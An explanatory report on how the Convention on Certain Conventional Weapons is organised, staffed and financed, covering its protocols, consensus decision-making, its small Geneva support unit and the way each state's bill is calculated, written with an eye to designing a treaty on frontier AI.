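# The institutional base of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and what a treaty on frontier AI would need

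## What is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and what institutions does its text provide?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, is a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Governments negotiated it under United Nations auspices in 1979 and 1980 and adopted it in Geneva on 10 October 1980. It entered into force in 1983. It belongs to international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Most of its rules govern how armies use a weapon and leave states free to build and store it.

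The Convention had 128 parties (formally "High Contracting Parties") in March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the membership list of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel are all parties, though none of them has joined the separate treaties that ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Iran, North Korea, Syria and Indonesia are not parties. Nor are Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam, which signed in 1981 or 1982 but never ratified.

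The treaty comes in two layers. A framework text of eleven articles covers general business such as joining, amending and leaving. The rules on weapons themselves are in five protocols, and each state chooses which of these to accept. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can add others later. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and only for states that accept it. Participation is uneven as a result:

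| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body | 1980 | 121 |
| II (original) | Mines and booby-traps | 1980 | 96 |
| II (amended) | Mines and booby-traps, stricter rules | 1996 | 107 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 117 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 1995 | 111 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 99 |

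Protocol II appears twice because the parties rewrote it in 1996, and a state that joined the old version is not automatically bound by the new one. A 2001 amendment that extended Protocols I, III and IV to civil wars also binds only the states that accept it, which 90 of the 128 parties have done. UNODA describes the design as flexible because the parties can address a new weapon by adding a protocol without reopening the rest. The drawback is that an outsider can learn rather little about a state's commitments from its membership alone.

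### A treaty without an organisation

Some treaties create an organisation to serve them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 set one up in The Hague with its own director-general, budget and inspectors. A standing secretariat like this has staff who work between the parties' meetings. They can collect reports and chase late ones, build up expertise, prepare drafts and, where the treaty allows it, carry out inspections. If a treaty has no secretariat, its only institution is the meetings of its parties, and somebody else has to book the room, hire the interpreters and send out the bills.

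The 1980 framework text has articles on scope, relations with other agreements, signature, ratification, entry into force, dissemination to armed forces, treaty relations in wartime, review and amendment, withdrawal, the depositary and the authentic languages. It does not create a secretariat or a body to check whether states comply, and none of its articles covers a budget or schedules regular meetings.

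The text does provide a depositary, the official who keeps the original of a treaty and records which states have joined. Article 10 gives this job to the UN Secretary-General, who informs all states of signatures, ratifications, acceptances of protocols, dates of entry into force and withdrawals. The work is mostly clerical. His one weightier duty comes from Article 8, on conferences, and it also leaves him little discretion.

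Any party may propose an amendment to the Convention, or to a protocol it has accepted, by sending the proposal to the depositary. The depositary passes it to all the parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the depositary must promptly convene one. States outside the treaty may attend as observers, and only the parties to a protocol can adopt changes to it. A proposal for a new protocol, on a category of conventional weapon that the existing ones do not cover, needs the same majority to bring about a conference, but all states are invited to that conference and may take full part, whether or not they are parties to the Convention.

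The minimum of eighteen was demanding in 1983, when the treaty had only just received the twenty ratifications it needed to enter into force. It matters less now that the treaty has 128 parties. If the required majority is of all parties, it is now 65. The wording arguably also allows a majority of only the parties that reply, in which case the minimum could still matter.

Article 8 also allowed a single party to ask the depositary to call a conference if ten years passed after entry into force without one. The conference would review how the whole treaty was working and consider amendments and new protocols. It could also consider whether to provide for another conference after a similar period. The first review conference opened in 1995. According to the United Nations record of the 2016 conference, the parties invoked the clause on further conferences in 2001, when they agreed to meet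 again by 2006. The later conferences have followed a five-year schedule because the parties decided to hold them, though the framework text alone would have allowed a full decade without a meeting.

### What two of the protocols add

Two later protocols contain more institutional provisions. The texts are in the International Committee of the Red Cross's booklet *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005).

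Article 13 of Amended Protocol II, on mines, requires its parties to hold a conference every year. There they review how the protocol is working, discuss national reports, prepare for review conferences and consider technologies that protect civilians from mines. Each party reports annually to the depositary on subjects such as mine clearance and legislation, and the depositary circulates the reports before the conference. The parties and any outside states that take part share the conference's costs according to the UN scale of assessment (the formula for dividing the UN's budget among its members), adjusted for the different membership.

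Protocol V, on unexploded and abandoned munitions, has nearly the same cost clause in its Article 10, but sets no fixed schedule for its conference. The conference takes place when a majority of the protocol's parties, and at least eighteen, agree to hold one. In practice, they have also held it every year.

These conferences are modest. The 2025 conference under Amended Protocol II lasted one day, 11 November, and an Argentine ambassador presided. UNODA (2025) lists its documents, which included a report on improvised explosive devices, an analysis of the national reports, two cost estimates for the following year and twenty working papers.

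Neither protocol creates a secretariat, and neither cost clause covers the Convention's own review conferences. The parties have filled these gaps through rules of procedure. In the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), Rule 16 again divides the costs by the UN scale, and Rules 14 and 15 provide a secretariat for the conference only. The secretariat interprets speeches, translates and distributes documents, makes recordings and manages the archives, but it is not tasked with following up on what states do afterwards. A small Implementation Support Unit within UNODA, which the parties added later, does that kind of work between meetings.

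### One year of meetings

On 12 November 2025 the parties settled their programme for 2026, a review conference year. Paragraph 19 of the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) contains the list:

| Meeting | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September | 10 |
| Preparatory committee for the review conference | 7–9 September | 3 |
| Experts' meeting, Protocol V | 9 November | 1 |
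| Experts' group, Amended Protocol II | 10–11 November | 2 |
| Conference, Protocol V | 12 November | 1 |
| Conference, Amended Protocol II | 13 November | 1 |
| Seventh Review Conference | 16–20 November | 5 |
| Total | | 23 |

The listed meetings take up less than five working weeks, and ten of the days fall in one fortnight in November. Ten days are for autonomous weapons. The list doesn't include a separate annual meeting of the parties, which takes decisions in the years between review conferences.

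Of the 23 days, only 13 November, the date of the conference under Amended Protocol II, follows from a treaty duty to meet every year. The parties scheduled the other 22 by agreement, and they can drop such meetings the next year. They also made the whole programme "subject to available resources", and in the same sentence recalled an earlier appeal to pay what they owed.

### Consensus

The parties take decisions by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blames this practice for the outcome of the 2021 review conference, where a few countries prevented any progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons.

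The treaty does not contain the consensus rule. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, pointed out that the word "consensus" does not occur in Article 8. A conference adopts additional protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the Convention in 1980 without a vote, which became a precedent. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, explains that they did not vote because the delegates could not agree on how to do so.

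The rules of procedure refer back to the Convention and to practice under it. Under Rule 34 of the 2006 draft, the review conference decides "in accordance with Article 8". The United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013), which apply to Amended Protocol II, refer to "established practice under the Convention". By contrast, the mandate of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, includes an explicit instruction to work by consensus (UNODA, 2026).

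The parties could arguably vote if they wanted to, and the IFSH brief urges them to move to majority decisions. But each review conference adopts its rules at the start, and as long as it does so by consensus, a state that values its veto can block the change.

Consensus also has advantages. The preamble stresses that all states should join, "especially the militarily significant States", and these states are probably the least willing to accept a forum that can outvote them. Working by consensus, the parties were still able to ban blinding lasers in 1995, rewrite the rules on mines in 1996 and add Protocol V in 2003.

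Either a veto or a shortage of staff can cause a conference to achieve little, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. The difference matters when judging the Convention's institutions. A larger secretariat would probably not have changed the positions of the countries that objected in 2021, but a lack of money can lead to cancelled meetings or missing translations under any voting rule.

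### The expert group

Much of the substantive work takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts. The groups under the Convention are open-ended, which in UN usage means that any party may take part. Participants represent governments, so a group is not the small panel of specialists its name suggests.

The current group deals with autonomous weapons, which use sensor data to select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. The review conference of December 2016 created the group by a decision, recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), and the group has worked since 2017. The annual meeting of 2023 gave it a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meet ten days a year and report to the review conference of 2026. The mandate also requires the group to work and adopt its report by consensus, a rule that the treaty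 itself does not contain.

An expert group reports to the parties but cannot make law itself. The parties may open negotiations, adopt a protocol, extend the group's mandate or do nothing. A protocol takes effect only after twenty states have accepted it. Protocol V came about this way, after two years of work by government experts. Progress on autonomous weapons has been slower. The expert group on these weapons adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, and in November 2026 the review conference agreed on another two years of expert work towards an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts are also to recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding.

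The parties can create an expert group by a simple decision, without amending the treaty, and the group needs no staff of its own. They can assign it a new technology to examine, and every government can follow the discussion from the beginning. The arrangement is fragile, however, because a group lasts only as long as its mandate and any single party can block its renewal.

The Convention's 128 member governments meet for a few weeks a year, and the treaty has no organisation of its own. Anyone drafting an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, would need to know how much governments can do through such a treaty before choosing an equally light design.

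## Who runs the Convention from day to day?

Two officials in Geneva look after the Convention between its meetings. They make up the Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created in November 2009, almost 26 years after the treaty entered into force. The unit is part of UNODA's Geneva branch, so its members are UN staff, but the parties' contributions pay for their posts.

### How the unit came about

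Before 2009 the Geneva branch did the work itself. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2010), the branch's director told the parties in November 2008 that two political affairs officers worked on the Convention. The parties paid for one of them, and the UN's regular budget paid for the other and for a documentation officer.

By then the workload had grown. Amended Protocol II and Protocol V had each brought a yearly conference and national reports, and the 2006 review conference had added a report on compliance with the whole Convention. In October 2008 the presiding officers of the annual meeting and the two protocol conferences proposed a support unit with three full-time professionals. They argued that it would give the parties steadier help and preserve the treaty's institutional memory. The Biological Weapons Convention already had a similar unit of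 three, which cost about 500,000 dollars a year.

Most delegations that spoke liked the idea of a unit, but several asked what it would cost. Japan asked how the parties would divide the costs, and the United States agreed that the Convention needed a unit but would not support one without detailed figures. The meeting's secretary-general could offer only a rough estimate of 400,000 dollars for two professional posts. India did not object to the unit, but thought the Geneva branch should get more money from the UN's regular budget. The parties put off the decision for a year.

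In October 2009, Babacar Carlos Mbaye of Senegal, who was to chair that year's meeting, submitted a two-page draft decision, the United Nations' *Establishment of an implementation support unit* (2009). The United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2011) covers the debate on it. Mbaye told the parties that it was virtually impossible to manage so many parallel activities with the resources available. Switzerland said that the Convention needed its own secretariat. Canada, which initially had reservations, now supported the proposal because the support budget had not kept pace with the number of protocols.

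Japan remained doubtful. Its delegate thought that existing staff already performed the tasks in the draft, and he asked for job descriptions to show why three more people were necessary. This was a fair request, since the draft mostly gave existing work a more secure basis. Norway saw no need for a new mechanism for the time being. India asked for the draft to also provide for strengthening the Geneva branch and to make the unit subject to review by the review conference.

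By the end of the meeting, the parties had agreed to create the unit. UN Geneva (2009) reported that they wanted continuity and stable professional services. The decision included India's remark about a stronger Geneva branch, and none of the doubters blocked it. The unit now has two posts, one fewer than the draft proposed.

### Its tasks and its staff

The mandate is mainly office work. The table lists the tasks as UNODA summarises them, with examples from the year to September 2025 taken from the CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025).

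| Task | Examples from 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| Administer meetings and prepare their documents | Papers and support for the annual meeting, the protocol conferences and the expert group |
| Help parties communicate with each other and with organisations | Mailing list, website and meeting pages |
| Receive and pass on information | Database of national reports, reminder letters |
| Help parties carry out the Convention, on request | Offers of training and advice on reporting |
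| Encourage more states to join | Letters to states outside Amended Protocol II and Protocol V |
| Other duties that the parties assign | Regular updates on who has paid |

The work in the last row takes more effort than it might seem. The unit monitors the Convention's finances, helps the UN Office at Geneva prepare invoices, and contacts governments that have not paid. It therefore spends part of its time securing funding for its own posts.

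One of the two posts is at grade P-4 and the other at P-3, on a UN professional scale that runs from P-1 up to P-5, with directors above it. A P-3 post normally requires at least five years of relevant experience and a P-4 post at least seven. People at these grades are experienced specialists, but they rank well below the ambassadors they advise. Both posts are fixed-term, so each appointment ends on a set date unless the UN renews it.

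Both posts were filled in September 2025. The unit reported that keeping them filled would require sustained, timely and predictable funding. A reserve called the Working Capital Fund helps cover the unit's cash needs during the year. The Geneva branch handles personnel matters under UN rules, so if one of the two staff members leaves, the unit has half its staff until a replacement is hired through UN recruitment.

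The branch can help at busy times. The United Nations names three of its political affairs staff as the secretariat of the annual meeting in November 2025, though the unit has only two posts. A count of the unit's staff leaves out this extra help, but the branch also has other treaties and forums to serve.

### How a meeting comes about

The annual meeting of 2025 is a good example of how the work is divided, partly because it nearly went without a chair.

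Preparation for the meeting of 12 to 14 November 2025 began a year earlier. In November 2024 the parties set the dates and agreed that the chair should come from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. Both decisions required consensus, so any party could have held them up. The parties also have to approve cost estimates before the UN Office at Geneva can send invoices, and governments that pay late can put a meeting at risk even after approving its estimated cost.

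The bloc then had to find a candidate. On 12 September 2025 its coordinator told the support unit that it could not name one. The Western group gave the same answer on 23 September and the Eastern European group on 29 September. The unit could coordinate with the groups and pass on their replies, but it had no mandate to appoint a chair.

On 17 October, less than four weeks before the opening, the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, Uganda's deputy permanent representative in Geneva. The nomination came with a proposal to cut the meeting from three days to one and drop the general debate. The parties accepted both through a silence procedure, in which a written proposal passes unless a party objects by a deadline. One objection would have reopened the search. Varella (2025) writes in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, an account for the disarmament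 group Reaching Critical Will, that Kafeero told delegates his nomination depended on the shorter format.

Meanwhile, the unit had to prepare papers for a meeting without knowing who would chair it or how long it would last. The programme issued by the United Nations (2025) on 17 September still had a full second day, covering autonomous weapons, finances, the unit's own report and emerging issues. Most of this preparation was no longer useful a month later.

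The unit sent practical information to delegations on 23 October and asked governments to submit working papers at least a week before the meeting so that it could format and circulate them. It received nineteen, according to UNODA's meeting page. A draft of the final report went out on 7 November and a revised version on 11 November, the day before the meeting opened. Circulating a draft early gives delegations time to consult their capitals and lets the secretariat find out which sentences governments will object to.

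The UN Office at Geneva provided the room in the Palais des Nations, along with translation and interpretation. The official languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Translation takes time. The English original of the unit's report is dated 17 September, and the French version 3 October. If translators or interpreters are unavailable, a meeting can be delayed or go ahead with reduced services, which tends to hurt delegations that do not work comfortably in English. The Geneva branch and the unit can press the conference services for help but do not manage them.

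Governments take back control once a meeting begins. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2025) placed the adoption of the agenda and the confirmation of the rules of procedure near the top. A party that objects to either can hold up the meeting before it reaches any substantive issue. The last obstacle is the adoption of the final report, which contains the decisions on the following year's meetings. In 2025 the parties adopted it the same day.

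More staff would have spared the unit some rushed work in October 2025, but it would not have produced a candidate for the chair.

### The UN's cash shortage

The Convention depends on the UN for staff and services, so it is exposed to the UN's financial trouble. The UN has been short of cash for years because some member states, including large contributors, pay late or only in part. It restricted hiring from 2023. In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched a reform programme called UN80, and later that year he proposed to cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent and to remove nearly a fifth of the posts it funds.

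These measures applied to the UN as a whole and affect the Convention indirectly. The Convention's parties pay for its support unit and their meetings, so a cut to the UN's regular budget does not in itself abolish either of the unit's posts. But the officials who recruit the unit's staff, issue the Convention's invoices and schedule its interpreters also work for many other bodies. If the UN has fewer of these officials, the parties could wait longer for services even if they pay in full.

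UNODA also has to divide its attention between the Convention and many other responsibilities. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) lists the General Assembly's resolution on the Convention among dozens of mandates for the office, including others on nuclear weapons, outer space, small arms and the military use of AI. The plan was also based on the assumption that the political climate would favour disarmament, which was optimistic given the conditions in 2025.

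The Convention's own records show smaller effects than the general figures might suggest. The autonomous weapons group held both of its five-day sessions in 2025. The support unit was fully staffed that September, and the documents for the November meeting were available in all the official languages. Neither the unit's report nor the meeting's final report attributes a lost day to the UN's shortage. The final report describes the cut from three days to one alongside the search for a chair.

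The 2026 programme includes a proviso about available resources, which the parties had already attached to the 2025 meeting. The proviso covers both unpaid contributions from the parties and a shortage of UN services, so it does not show which of the two they feared more.

### National reports

The unit collects national reports, which are the easiest part of its output to count. Under the compliance mechanism of 2006, each party should report every year on how it carries out the Convention. The form covers training for the armed forces, information for civilians, technical requirements, legislation and international assistance. These reports are in addition to those under Amended Protocol II and Protocol V.

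The CCW Implementation Support Unit had received 833 compliance reports by August 2024, according to its *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024). On average, 38 per cent of parties filed each year. The counts for selected years are below, with the shares calculated from them.

| Year | Parties | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 102 | 28 | 27% |
| 2010 | 111 | 29 | 26% |
| 2013 | 115 | 49 | 43% |
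| 2017 | 123 | 58 | 47% |
| 2019 | 125 | 45 | 36% |
| 2022 | 125 | 60 | 48% |
| 2024 (to August) | 127 | 55 | 43% |

The rise after 2010 is probably the best numerical evidence that the unit made a difference. The share of parties reporting had been stuck at a little over a quarter, and it climbed to 47 per cent within about five years of the unit's creation. Reminders and a named contact could plausibly have that effect. But the mechanism was new in 2007, and reporting might have risen anyway as governments got used to it. The dip in 2019 followed the financial breakdown of 2017, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

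Compliance reporting has shown no lasting improvement since the mid-2010s. The annual share of parties that report has never reached half, and about 40 parties have never filed a report. Nineteen of those are in Africa and eleven in Asia. Three European states have filed every year. Some non-reporters may lack the staff to fill in the forms, while others may see little reason to do so, since nothing happens to a party that ignores the reminder letters.

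A filed report may also contain little news. Of the 55 parties that reported in 2024, 49 indicated no change in how they inform soldiers and civilians about the Convention, and 44 reported no change in legislation. These reports may be accurate, because a country does not need a new weapons law every year. But the filing rate is a poor guide to whether armies follow the rules.

The unit did try to make more use of the reports. In response to requests from the Convention's officeholders in 2022, it summarised the answers under each heading. Even this six-page overview of documents the unit was already collecting depended on voluntary contributions to a separate UNODA project.

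### Paying for delegates to attend

Many governments have no disarmament specialist in Geneva and cannot easily send one. The Sponsorship Programme, which the 2006 review conference created, pays for delegates' travel, hotels and daily expenses. A steering committee chooses the recipients, and the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, a foundation that works on mine clearance, handles the bookings. The support unit issues the call for applications, helps with the selection and briefs the delegates.

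The United Nations' *Rapport sur le Programme de parrainage* (2025) lists one sponsored delegate per country at each meeting. Sixteen countries, including Bangladesh, Cameroon, Sierra Leone and Ukraine, received support for the March 2025 session of the autonomous weapons group, and six received it for the September session. Only Côte d'Ivoire and Guatemala had sponsored delegates at the annual meeting of November 2024. The United Nations (2022) recorded three countries with sponsored delegates at the July 2022 session on autonomous weapons.

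The programme also supports states outside the treaty, such as Iran, in the hope that they will join. Attending the expert group lets them see how the Convention works before they accept any obligations.

The programme costs very little. From January to mid-September 2025 it spent 53,611 Swiss francs, of which 37,352 went on travel. It received only 21,185 francs in the same period, from Australia and the Philippines, so its balance fell from 83,401 to 50,975 francs. Another year with the same shortfall would leave it with less than 20,000. The recent donor base looks narrow compared with the programme's first three years, when, by 2009, it had attracted at least eleven donor countries and the European Commission.

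Sponsorship lets more countries attend, which matters because the states with the largest armies can send teams of lawyers and officers. It is less clear whether a single sponsored delegate changes the outcome. The delegate can report home and speak for a country that would otherwise be absent, but may not return for the next session.

### Advice to the chairs

The unit also supports the people who run the meetings, though this work leaves fewer traces. It briefs incoming officeholders, drafts programmes of work and advises on procedure during sessions. Chairs change and usually have other diplomatic duties, and a new chair needs to know what earlier meetings decided and which wording governments have already rejected.

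The Implementation Support Unit helped the chair of the autonomous weapons group hold many informal consultations in 2025, including four between the formal sessions. It also helped the president of the 2024 annual meeting with the General Assembly's yearly resolution on the Convention. It suggested and contacted speakers for the experts' meetings under the two protocols.

There is no good measure of how well this advice works. A chair may avoid a procedural dispute because an official warned of it the evening before, but the final report will not show this. Some of the strongest arguments for the unit in 2009 concerned this sort of continuity, so counting reports and meetings probably understates the unit's value.

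### What two officials cannot do

The unit has no laboratory, no inspectors and no technical research staff. When the parties discuss how a weapon detects its target or how reliably a fuse works, they have to get the knowledge from governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross, universities and other outsiders. The unit can find an expert and arrange a presentation, but it could hardly test the expert's claims. A delegation that distrusts another government's technical evidence cannot turn to the unit for an independent analysis.

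The unit's mandate is to receive and circulate information and to help parties that ask. It does not check whether national reports are true. The compliance mechanism of 2006 provides for a pool of experts, nominated by the parties, who can help settle concerns about a party's obligations. This is assistance between governments, and it gives the unit no right to visit a military depot or demand a document.

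Some of these limits exist because the team is small. With a few more people, it could follow up individually with the 40 or so parties that have never filed a report, turn useful practice from one country's report into advice for another, or prepare technical background papers before the expert group meets. The two staff members also have to fit such work around scheduled meetings. For 2026, the unit named preparing the review conference as one of its main priorities and also planned to offer more reporting training.

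Extra staff would not give the unit the authority to check compliance. The parties would have to grant it new powers, and since their practice is to decide by consensus, a government that did not want its arsenal examined could block the change.

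## Who pays, and how is each state's bill worked out?

The parties, not the UN's regular budget, pay for the Convention's meetings and support unit. Their bills for 2025 totalled 1,362,200 dollars, according to the CCW Implementation Support Unit.

The cost averages about 10,600 dollars for each of the 128 parties, but the bills vary enormously because each party pays roughly according to the size of its economy.

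### The formula

The parties divide the costs by the UN scale of assessment, a method they took over from earlier disarmament conferences. The United Nations' *Estimated Costs 2013 Group of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2012), a note on a two-day meeting under Amended Protocol II, summarises it. As a formula:

**State's bill = estimated cost × state's UN rate ÷ sum of the UN rates of all states sharing the cost**

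The UN General Assembly sets the rates every three years, mainly on the basis of national income. They range from 0.001 to 22 per cent. The rates of all UN members add up to 100 per cent, but those of the Convention's parties add up to slightly less, so charging each party its UN rate would leave part of the cost uncovered. Dividing each party's rate by the sum of the parties' rates spreads that part among them.

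A reasonable estimate of this sum for the 2025 bills is 97.5 per cent. Most large economies are parties, and the bigger states that are not, such as Indonesia and Iran, each have a rate below 1 per cent. The table applies the formula to three parties, using the UN scale for 2025 to 2027.

| Party | UN rate | Calculation | Approximate bill for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 1,362,200 × 22 ÷ 97.5 | $307,000 |
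| Canada | about 2.54% | 1,362,200 × 2.54 ÷ 97.5 | $35,500 |
| Burundi | 0.001% | 1,362,200 × 0.001 ÷ 97.5 | $14, raised to $100 |

Burundi's bill is higher than the formula suggests because there is a minimum contribution of 100 dollars, which helps cover the expense of collecting the money. The parties adopted this minimum in November 2017 as part of a set of financial measures, which appear in the United Nations report of that year's annual meeting. The 2021 review conference gathered the financial rules into an annex of the United Nations' *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022). The example assumes that the minimum still applied in 2025.

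These results are approximate. If the parties' rates added up to 97 or 98 per cent instead of 97.5, the American bill would change by about 1,600 dollars. The calculation also divides the whole 1.36 million dollars among all parties, although only the parties to Amended Protocol II and Protocol V share the costs of those protocols' meetings. A party that has joined neither would pay somewhat less. Actual invoices can also include debts or credits from earlier years.

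China and the United States together pay roughly 43 per cent of the total, with China's rate at about 20 per cent. These shares follow from the UN scale, so the parties do not have to negotiate a new division of costs every year. But the Convention's finances depend heavily on two governments paying on time.

### Absent parties and visiting states

Under the 2017 measures, a party pays for every meeting it is entitled to attend as a member, whether or not it sends anyone. The United Nations report of November 2025 lists 85 parties as participants, so more than 40 others shared the cost of a meeting they did not attend. Because states cannot avoid a bill by staying away, the UN has a stable list of payers.

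States outside the Convention pay only for meetings they attend. In 2012 the UN secretariat charged them at their own UN rate. The 2017 measures include them in the adjusted scale and provide for invoicing them after the meeting, since their attendance is uncertain beforehand. The parties' first invoices are calculated as if only parties will attend. The UN takes the other states' contributions into account when it closes the accounts.

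A state outside the Convention pays only towards the meetings it attends, and the sums are small. One with a UN rate of 0.3 per cent would owe about 600 dollars for an annual meeting costing 195,100 dollars. Egypt, Thailand and four other such states attended the November 2025 meeting and helped pay for it.

### What the money buys

The estimates for 2026 show where most of the money goes. They come from three United Nations papers submitted to the parties: *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025), which also covers the support unit; *Estimated Costs Preparatory Committee meeting for the 2026 Seventh Review Conference* (2025); and *Estimated Costs 2026 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

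| Item | Length | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support unit's staff | Full year | $620,900 |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | 10 days | $325,400 |
| Review conference | 5 days | $299,100 |
| Preparatory committee | 3 days | $99,400 |
| Total of these items | | $1,344,800 |

The total excludes meetings under the two protocols, which have their own estimates. For example, a one-day conference under Protocol V was expected to cost 82,300 dollars in 2022, according to the United Nations' *Estimated Costs Sixteenth Conference of the High Contracting Parties to Protocol V* (2021).

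The two officials in the support unit, who need paying all year, cost 222,400 dollars more than the review conference and its preparatory committee combined. Each post costs about 310,000 dollars on average, which is probably well above what the staff members take home, since the cost of a UN post normally includes pension contributions, allowances and overheads. A third official at the same average cost would add nearly a quarter to the 2025 total, which helps explain why governments asked so many questions about money before creating the unit.

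Longer meetings cost less per day. The UN also priced the expert group at 442,700 dollars for 15 days and 560,000 dollars for 20 days, so each additional week costs 117,300 dollars. Canada pays about 2.6 per cent of the total, so its share of an extra week would be around 3,100 dollars. The parties nevertheless kept to ten days for 2026, as the group's mandate provided. Cost alone seems unlikely to explain why a government that pays its contributions would refuse to meet for longer.

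Much of a meeting's cost depends little on its length. For a three-day annual meeting in 2024, the United Nations (2023) estimated 55,700 dollars for interpretation and meeting services and 89,100 dollars for translating documents, including summary records. Equipment, administrative help and other items brought the estimate to 185,800 dollars, and a 5 per cent reserve raised it to 195,100. The estimate includes a 13 per cent charge for the UN's support costs. Shortening such a meeting saves on interpretation, but governments may still want the same papers in six languages. The two-day expert meeting of 2013 had no translation budget and an estimated cost of 33,200 dollars.

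The parties approved the figures for 2026 as part of a five-year budget at the end of 2021. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Overview of financial situation* (2023) gives an estimate of 1,362,200 dollars for 2023, the same as for 2025. Governments can plan for a bill that hardly changes, and the UN can send invoices before the year begins. But an old estimate can be too low if prices rise, or if the dollar falls against the Swiss franc, in which the UN has to pay many of its Geneva costs.

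### Credits for some, debts for others

Two features made this system fragile. One was the way the UN handled surpluses.

The UN sends invoices based on estimates, and the actual costs are often lower. It used to close the accounts every year and return the difference as credits to the states that had paid in full, while other states still had not paid. The United Nations' *Financial predictability and sustainability of UN assessed contributions* (2019) describes the result for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and adds that all the disarmament conventions based in Geneva faced similar problems.

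To illustrate what went wrong, suppose ten states with equal rates share a budget of 1,000,000 dollars, so each owes 100,000. Nine pay, so the UN receives 900,000 dollars. The meetings cost exactly that much, and the UN spends all the cash.

The UN then closes the accounts. Each state's final share is 90,000 dollars, a tenth of the actual cost, so the nine that paid have each overpaid by 10,000. The UN owes them a total of 90,000 dollars in credits but has no cash left, so it can cover the credits only if the tenth state pays its debt, which is now 90,000 dollars. Until then, the credits are an unfunded liability, an obligation without money set aside to meet it.

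The tenth state also benefits, because its bill has fallen from 100,000 to 90,000 dollars and it has kept the money in the meantime. The states that paid on time have the same final share, but they had to pay more up front and wait for their credits. The 2019 paper proposed ending this advantage by keeping a late payer's debt at the original amount unless the actual costs were higher.

Such problems could stay hidden for years. Kolarov, a UNODA official, noted in *Financing the Implementation of the Convention*, a presentation on the landmine treaty, that overpayments by some states often masked the old debts of others. An account could hold enough cash for the next meeting even though some of it was owed back to the states that had overpaid. If those states used their credits to reduce their next payments, the shortfall would show.

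The amounts were also large under the Convention. After the UN closed the accounts for 2018 to 2022, the support unit reported about 2.1 million dollars in overpayments, more than one and a half times the bill for a normal year. Governments could use these credits against their invoices for 2023 and 2024, or give some of the money to the Working Capital Fund. A treaty can therefore collect more than it spends over several years and still lack cash for a particular meeting if payments arrive too late.

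### Umoja and cash in advance

The other source of fragility was a rule that the UN must have money in hand before it commits to spending it. The rule was old, but the UN began to enforce it much more strictly in November 2015, when it introduced Umoja, a computer system for accounting, staffing and travel across the organisation. The UN was also working to bring its accounts into line with international standards at the time.

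*Pay up in the name of BW disarmament*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, quotes the support unit's 2016 explanation that, under the stricter regime, the UN could not convene a meeting or renew a staff contract unless it had received the necessary cash and states had paid their previous arrears in full. In early 2017 the unit had only enough money to extend its staff's contracts to the end of April.

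Suppose a five-day session costs 100,000 dollars, again an invented figure. States pay 96,000 dollars on time, but one state fails to pay the remaining 4,000, which is a fifth of the cost of one day. The UN cannot commit to the session until it has the full amount, so delegates lose all five days if the missing money does not arrive.

The UN then has 96,000 dollars that it cannot spend on the session. Under the crediting practice, this money would eventually go back to the states that paid it, while the debtor would still owe its share. Under the strict wording of 2016, an unpaid bill from an earlier year could block even a fully funded session.

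Umoja made it harder to cover a temporary funding gap. According to The Trench, money for one purpose could not easily be used for another, even briefly, so if the salary budget ran out, funds reserved for interpretation could not fill the gap. The article describes this for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose small support unit also belongs to UNODA. It criticizes Umoja but places most of the responsibility on governments that did not pay.

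The 2017 measures added a deadline to the cash rule: a meeting's full budget should be in the account at least 90 days before it opens. If it is not, the chair may propose a shorter meeting, less interpretation or informal sessions, but the parties must approve any such change. In the example above, the parties could save the session by dropping a day, but they would have to agree in time, and a state that wanted the full week could object.

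The 90-day deadline is hard to meet for meetings early in the year. The expert group's first session of 2026 was due to begin on 2 March, so the deadline fell on 2 December 2025, less than three weeks after the parties approved the meeting on 12 November. A government whose financial year starts in January may not be able to pay an invoice for 2026 in November 2025. Because of this problem, the parties gave the expert group's first session of 2018 two possible dates, one in April and a fallback in August.

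The UN has not always insisted on the full 90 days. The 2023 annual meeting opened on 15 November, so the deadline fell in mid-August. The CCW Implementation Support Unit reported that the full funds arrived only in October, but the meeting still took place. The Unit warned that late payment could force the parties to cut meetings the following year.

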